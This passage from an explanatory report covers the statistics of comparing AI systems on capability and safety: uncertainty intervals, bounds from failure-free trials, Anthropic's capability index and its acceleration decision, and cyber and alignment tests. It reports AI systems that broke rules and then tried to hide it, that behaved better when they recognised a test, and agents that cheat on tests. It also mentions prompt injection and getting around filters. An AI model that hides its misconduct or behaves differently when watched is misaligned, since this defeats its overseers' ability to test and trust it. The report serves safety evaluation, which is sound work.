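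More votes make a small lead statistically clear, but the lead stays small and could depend on one small group of visitors. A website without that group might rank the systems in the opposite order. The top ranks in an arena can also be sensitive because two systems are nearly tied, and a good interval for the gap between them would already show this.

### Tests of coverage

An analyst can measure coverage directly only by knowing the true values. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that the coverage of its rating intervals "cannot be evaluated on real data", so it ran a simulation. It invented ratings, generated votes from them using the Bradley-Terry model, and counted how often the intervals contained the invented ratings. Over 20 trials per setting, coverage was about right for every number of systems it tried.

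The simulation can't show how the intervals perform when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* found that the model is wrong for systems that give similar answers.

Real data allow partial checks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos come closest to a full check on an incomplete grid. They calibrated BenchPress's 90% ranges on published scores they had hidden, but each range covers only one score. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* describes a test on a complete grid that used 47 MMLU subjects to predict each system's range of ranks on ten others. The ranges reached their target for all 15 systems, but the target was only 45%.

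None of these studies tests intervals for overall ability or rank on a real grid with missing scores. An analyst could do this without knowing the true abilities by dividing the benchmarks at random into two halves, fitting the scale to each half and comparing the two estimates of the gap between each pair of systems. If the intervals have the right width, the two estimates should differ by more than 1.96 times their combined standard error for about 5% of pairs. A much higher share would show that the intervals leave out interaction or differences in settings. The test could still miss selective reporting, which can bias both halves in the same direction.

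### How far to rely on each method

Whether an uncertainty interval can be trusted depends partly on which sources of error it includes. The interval should also widen when little evaluation data links the two systems being compared, and the method that produces it should have passed a test on data its designers didn't generate.

| Method | Interval when bridges are few | Evidence on coverage |
|---|---|---|
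| Plain averages | Doesn't change, even with no bridge | Doesn't apply to systems that took different tests |
| Bradley-Terry ratings | Widens, but assumes that odds multiply along the chain | Simulations from the same model |
| Ability scale with a bootstrap | Usually widens, but can be erratic | Ho and colleagues tested predicted scores, not intervals |
| Matrix completion | Ranges for single scores widen | Ranges calibrated on hidden published scores |
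| Hierarchical models | Widens until the prior decides | Ranges for scores were somewhat too wide in the four-ability index |

The bootstrap is erratic because some resamples omit scores that link systems. In the four-system grid, resampling the five scores leaves out at least one of B's two scores 58% of the time. The data then no longer link A to C, so the penalty determines their relative positions.

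Some of Epoch AI's intervals from September 2026 suggest similar trouble. Qwen3-Max had an index value of 143.8 and a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8, which extends about four times as far above the value as below it, probably because the model had few scores and some resamples left out the weaker ones. GPT-5.1's interval was only 2.3 points wide, probably in part because its value was so close to that of GPT-5, which the scaling fixes at 150. The width of an interval on this scale therefore depends on more than how well the system has been tested.

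Arena's intervals are a reasonable guide to how a new round of similar votes would turn out, if each name refers to one fixed system. BenchPress's ranges have the advantage of being based on real prediction errors, but each range applies to only one benchmark.

A hierarchical model with an interaction term is in principle the best choice for the overall gap between two systems on a sparse grid, because it includes the error that more questions can't remove. Its coverage for that gap still needs testing, and on a small grid the estimated size of the interaction comes mostly from the prior. Analysts should therefore show the result for several interaction sizes. With very broad priors for everything else, the probability that C is stronger than A is 73% with no interaction, 64% with an interaction standard deviation of 0.3, and 60% with 0.5.

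## Comparing systems on safety

Safety decisions usually depend on a threshold. Before releasing a system, a developer wants to know whether it fails less often than some limit, or whether it can do something dangerous at all. A system's rank is not enough to determine either, because the safest of five systems may still be too dangerous to release, or all five may be safe enough. There is also less evidence to compare than for ordinary benchmarks, because developers run different private tests and the worst failures are rare.

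### Different tests and different safeguards

Developers change their safety tests even between their own releases. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a report called a system card with each major system. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic dropped Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, because recent systems had nearly mastered it, and added two newer tests. In July it also dropped CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities.

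Small changes to a private test can reverse a ranking. One Anthropic test measures the factor by which a system can speed up the training of a small language model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, earlier runs had used several types of processor, which affected the timings. When Anthropic reran the test on a single type, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 22 to 36, moving it ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, whose score stayed near 30.

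Safeguards can have a larger effect than anything in the test itself. Anthropic ran two systems on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, with and without the filters that block dangerous requests:

| System | Vulnerabilities reproduced without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 7.1% |

Opus 4.8 is the more dangerous system without filters but the less dangerous one with them. The first column matters if attackers might get around the filters, and the second shows what ordinary users can do. A safety comparison therefore has to state the safeguards as part of the system's configuration.

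### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%, or one failure in 100 uses. In general, the limit is about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

In Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 4.7 made any progress towards exploiting the browser's vulnerabilities in 250 trials with the filters on. The upper limit on how often they would make progress is 1.2% if the trials were independent. But the trials consisted of five attempts from each of 50 starting points, and if attempts from the same starting point always ended the same way, the limit would be 5.8%.

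Some failures are much rarer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early versions broke rules and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. At a rate of one in 100,000, a test of 300 trials has a 0.3% chance of revealing the problem. About 300,000 trials would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Ranking two safe systems takes far more data than checking both against a limit. If a system has no failures in 300 trials, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But if one system has no failures in 300 trials, the other would have to fail at least six times in 300 for a standard two-sided test to distinguish them. An 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% requires about 23,500 trials of each system.

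A record with no failures is also weaker evidence of safety if the developer tried several versions. If ten versions each have a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one completes 300 trials without a failure.

Systems may also behave better when they recognise a test. When Anthropic altered Opus 4.8's internal activity to make tests seem more realistic to it, deception and cooperation with misuse increased modestly. The resulting bias favours whichever system is best at recognising tests, and running more trials would not reduce it.

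The evidence a release needs depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that releasing a system above the limit is L times as costly as holding back one below it. If q is the probability that the system is above the limit, release has the lower expected cost when

L·q < 1 − q, or q < 1/(L + 1)

If every failure rate is considered equally likely before testing, 300 trials without a failure leave a probability q of 4.9% that the rate is above 1%. If L is 10, q has to be below 9.1%, so 300 trials are enough. If L is 50, q has to be below 2.0%, which would take about 390 trials without a failure.

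### How pooling can hide an outlier

Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but a safety test often looks for the exception. Suppose a developer's earlier systems failed about 2% of the time, and an analyst gives that history the weight of 100 trials. A new system then fails 3 times in 20. The pooled estimate is

(2 + 3) / (100 + 20) = 4.2%

although the system failed in 15% of its own trials. If the limit is 5%, the pooled estimate passes and the raw rate fails by a wide margin.

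The 95% credible interval, from 1.4% to 8.4%, excludes the observed failure rate of 15%. An exact 95% confidence interval based only on the 20 trials runs from 3% to 38%. If the true failure rate were 2%, three or more failures in 20 trials would occur only 0.7% of the time. The data therefore conflict with the history, and the estimate of 4.2% hides that conflict.

Analysts can allow for outliers in the prior. Suppose they assign a 10% probability that the new system is unlike its predecessors, in which case any failure rate is equally likely. After 3 failures in 20, that probability rises to 30%, and the estimated failure rate doubles to 8.4%. Analysts can also report the probability of exceeding the limit instead of the average. Even with the original prior, there is a 28% chance that the rate is above 5%, and a chance that large would be too high for most safety decisions.

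### Anthropic's index and the Mythos Preview decision

In April 2026 Anthropic used a version of Ho and colleagues' ability scale to help decide whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed a safety threshold for automated AI research. A system would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

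Recent systems beat the best human results on nearly all of Anthropic's tests of individual research tasks, so the tests no longer helped and the company looked at the overall trend in general capabilities. It reasoned that if these capabilities weren't improving faster than before, AI couldn't be causing an acceleration. Faster improvement would need further investigation, because more staff or computing power could also explain it.

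Anthropic fitted its scale to about 300 systems, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Values on the Anthropic index aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's because only a few systems and benchmarks linked the two sets of scores.

For error bars, Anthropic refitted the scale 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the middle 95% of the results. These bars are probably too short, because any two refits share most of their benchmarks. If a system's value behaves like an average over its benchmarks, and no refit uses a benchmark twice, then

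spread of the refits / true standard error = √((1 − 0.8) / 0.8) = 0.5

so the bars should be about twice as long to reflect the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic named that choice as its greatest uncertainty. It also noted that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview to measure it precisely.

Anthropic looked for acceleration using only the systems that had set a new high on its index. It fitted one line to the values before a breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three systems before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

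A single jump could produce nearly that whole range. Figures that Anthropic published with its next system, Claude Opus 4.7, put the older trend at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. If every earlier system had been exactly on the trend, and Mythos Preview had come T years after the breakpoint, the ratio would be about

1 + 5.8 / (13.6 · T)

A breakpoint six months earlier gives a ratio of 1.9, and one seven weeks earlier gives 4.2. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how much time the later line covers, even though the jump is the same.

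According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic had also set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points in the first chart. It corrected the mistake in the next system card. The mistake changed the index values but not the slope ratio, because it multiplied both slopes by the same factor.

### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic accepted that its capability trend had bent upward, but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. It gave four reasons:

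- Staff said in interviews that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI.
- Any acceleration before Mythos Preview came from earlier systems, so it doesn't show what Mythos Preview itself can do.
- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two.
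- Early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions shrank when Anthropic looked into them.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check them, because Anthropic withheld the details of the research. The second reason is correct about Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show whether earlier systems had already started a feedback loop.

The third reason depends on how strongly progress responds to productivity. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it had seen. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, the exponent is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. METR, the group behind the time-horizon measurements, later suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated their gains, which would make the effect smaller.

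Anthropic relied most on the daily experience of its staff, who found that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. It also surveyed 18 people. One thought the system could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier system.

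Anthropic therefore couldn't use the index to rule out acceleration, as it had intended. The index prompted an investigation, and the decision was then based on evidence from people inside the company.

### False alarms in acceleration tests

Ho and colleagues had already simulated how often such a test gives the wrong result. They generated artificial scores for systems and for benchmarks that became steadily harder, then fitted the ability scale and looked for a breakpoint. Unlike Anthropic, they let the fit choose the breakpoint. The test flagged a change if the slope after the breakpoint exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

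When all the simulated systems began to improve twice as fast, the test detected the change within two to three months under moderate noise. Raising the noise from half to four times the usual level made detection take about four times as long. With no acceleration, Ho and colleagues got false alarms in 38% of cases on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period they examined.

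With a false-positive rate of 38%, a negative result is more informative than a positive one. Suppose a real doubling has a 10% probability beforehand and the test would detect it 90% of the time. A positive result raises the probability only to 21%, while a negative result lowers it to 1.8%. This supports Anthropic's plan to use the index to rule out acceleration, but the test result for Mythos Preview was positive. The 38% rate doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's version, which used fewer systems, all from one company, and different breakpoints.

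On real scores, Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio was 1.95, just under the factor of 2 they required, so the increase would have triggered an alarm with a slightly lower cutoff. They called their method ad hoc and suggested borrowing from sequential testing, which is designed for data that analysts check repeatedly.

### The index in later system cards

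Anthropic continued to publish its index in later system cards:

| Month in 2026 | System | Index | 95% interval | Benchmarks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | not stated | 11 |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 67 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 46 |

Anthropic refits the whole scale each time, so older values change. Between the original cards and September, Mythos 5's value fell by 1.8 points and Opus 5's by 1.4. Both drops are larger than the 1.3-point lead Mythos 5.1 had over Opus 5 in September.

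Anthropic also changed which systems it counted as the frontier. In July, Opus 5 had the highest value yet, but Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation, noting that it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described Opus 5 as the previous frontier. With so few systems on the trend line, such choices can change the slope.

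The later cards mostly compare each new system with the old trend line. In June Anthropic argued that if AI were speeding up its own development, Mythos 5 would be further above the line than Mythos Preview had been, and it wasn't. This was weak evidence because only two months had passed. In that time the old trend would have added 2.3 points and a doubled rate would have added 4.7, but Mythos 5's interval extended about 4 points either way.

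By September, stronger evidence supported Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that raised the trend line without making it steeper. In the five months after Mythos Preview, the old rate would have added about 5.5 points and a doubled rate about 11. The published values rose by about 3 points, or 5 if Mythos Preview's value fell by as much as Mythos 5's when Anthropic refitted the scale. However, a shortage of hard benchmarks could hide an acceleration.

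A general index can also miss progress in the skill that matters. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on AI research, including a task that involved training a language model quickly on a limited budget. The results on that task were consistent with an above-trend increase in specific research skills. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level in research judgement, so METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic agreed that the system was below the threshold, but had mentioned early signs of potential acceleration in its August risk report.

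Mowshowitz (2026) does not accept Anthropic's position, and headed one section of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November system card, "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's name for the risk from automated research.

### Epoch AI's Cyber index

A general index is a poor guide to hacking ability if few of its benchmarks test hacking. Epoch AI's general index has almost no hacking benchmarks, so the group built a separate Cyber index with 34 additional benchmarks.

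Epoch AI first fits the general and cybersecurity benchmarks together with its older least-squares method, which puts the cybersecurity benchmarks' difficulties and slopes on the same scale as the others. It then re-estimates only the systems' abilities, using their cybersecurity scores, as it does for its mathematics and software versions. For the 90% intervals, it combines 200 bootstrap versions of the benchmark values with ten resamples of each system's scores, which gives 2,000 estimates.

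The Cyber index can include systems that have too few ordinary scores for the general index, such as an early version of Mythos Preview. It can also show that a system is unusually good at hacking for its general level. But the general values that Epoch AI displays beside it come from the newer Bayesian method, so a small gap between a system's two values may be due to the difference in methods.

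The Cyber index, like the mathematics and software versions, can't show whether hacking ability is growing faster than general ability over the long term. No index value corresponds to a particular danger, such as the ability to break into a company's network.

A direct test is better for that kind of threshold, and one success can be enough to show that a system has crossed it. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert over ten hours. The network lacked active defences, so the result shows a danger mainly to small, poorly protected organisations. Failures prove less, since a system may fail because of the test's limits. The same system did not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

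### Do safety scores follow general capability?

Ordinary benchmarks may not predict missing safety scores well. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's grid, a suite of safety tests had one of the smallest weights on the general factor, which suggests that safety scores don't closely follow general capability.

How systems compare on safety depends on what the tests measure. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues extracted a general capability score from ordinary benchmarks and correlated it with scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high, so a developer could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. A well-known test of truthfulness, for instance, largely measured general capability. For tests of hazardous knowledge the correlation was negative, because more capable systems know more that could help an attacker.

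Even dangerous abilities don't follow a general index closely enough to replace direct tests. Anthropic measured how often three systems could build a complete working exploit from known crashes in Firefox, with safeguards off:

| System | Anthropic index | Full exploits in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 221 (88%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 131 (52%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 22 (9%) |

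Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are level on the index but 36 percentage points apart on this test. That gap is about four standard errors even if we count only the 50 starting points as independent. The test covers few distinct bugs, though. When Anthropic first ran it, almost every success by Mythos Preview used the same two bugs.

Scores on tests of how a system behaves don't always follow its general ability. By Anthropic's measures, Opus 5 was better aligned (acted more as its developers intended) than Mythos 5, although the two had similar general abilities. Mythos 5.1 had a slightly higher index value than either but was slightly less well aligned than Opus 5.

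A better-behaved system can pose more risk. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned system so far and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the system to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. If a new system fails half as often per task but people give it three times as many risky tasks, failures on those tasks rise by 50%.

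### Giving every system the same tests

The simplest way to avoid a sparse grid is for one organisation to run every system on the same tests. Gray Swan, for example, has a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result on it so far.

Systems that took the same test can be compared without bridges or an ability scale, but the number of scenarios still limits the precision of the comparison. Suppose a test of how often agents cheat has 25 scenarios with the same number of runs each, and that system A cheats in 1% of runs, system B in 4% and system C in 50%. A system that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so the gap between A and B could come from a single scenario, however many runs there were. To produce the gap between B and C, the two systems must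 differ in at least 12 scenarios.

Developers can also test each other's systems. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public systems and published the results. This fills cells that would otherwise stay empty by applying each company's tests to systems it didn't build. Outside testers often depend on the developer for access and data. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access and relied partly on 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied.

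A shared safety test should use many different scenarios instead of repeating a few. Suppose the budget allows 300 runs per system, and all of a system's runs on a scenario end the same way. With 100 scenarios and three runs of each, a system with no failures has a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the share of similar scenarios in which it would fail. With ten scenarios and 30 runs of each, the limit is 26%. If testers can't run every system on every scenario, they can assign the scenarios at random, so that which results are missing doesn't depend on how well anyone expected a system to do.
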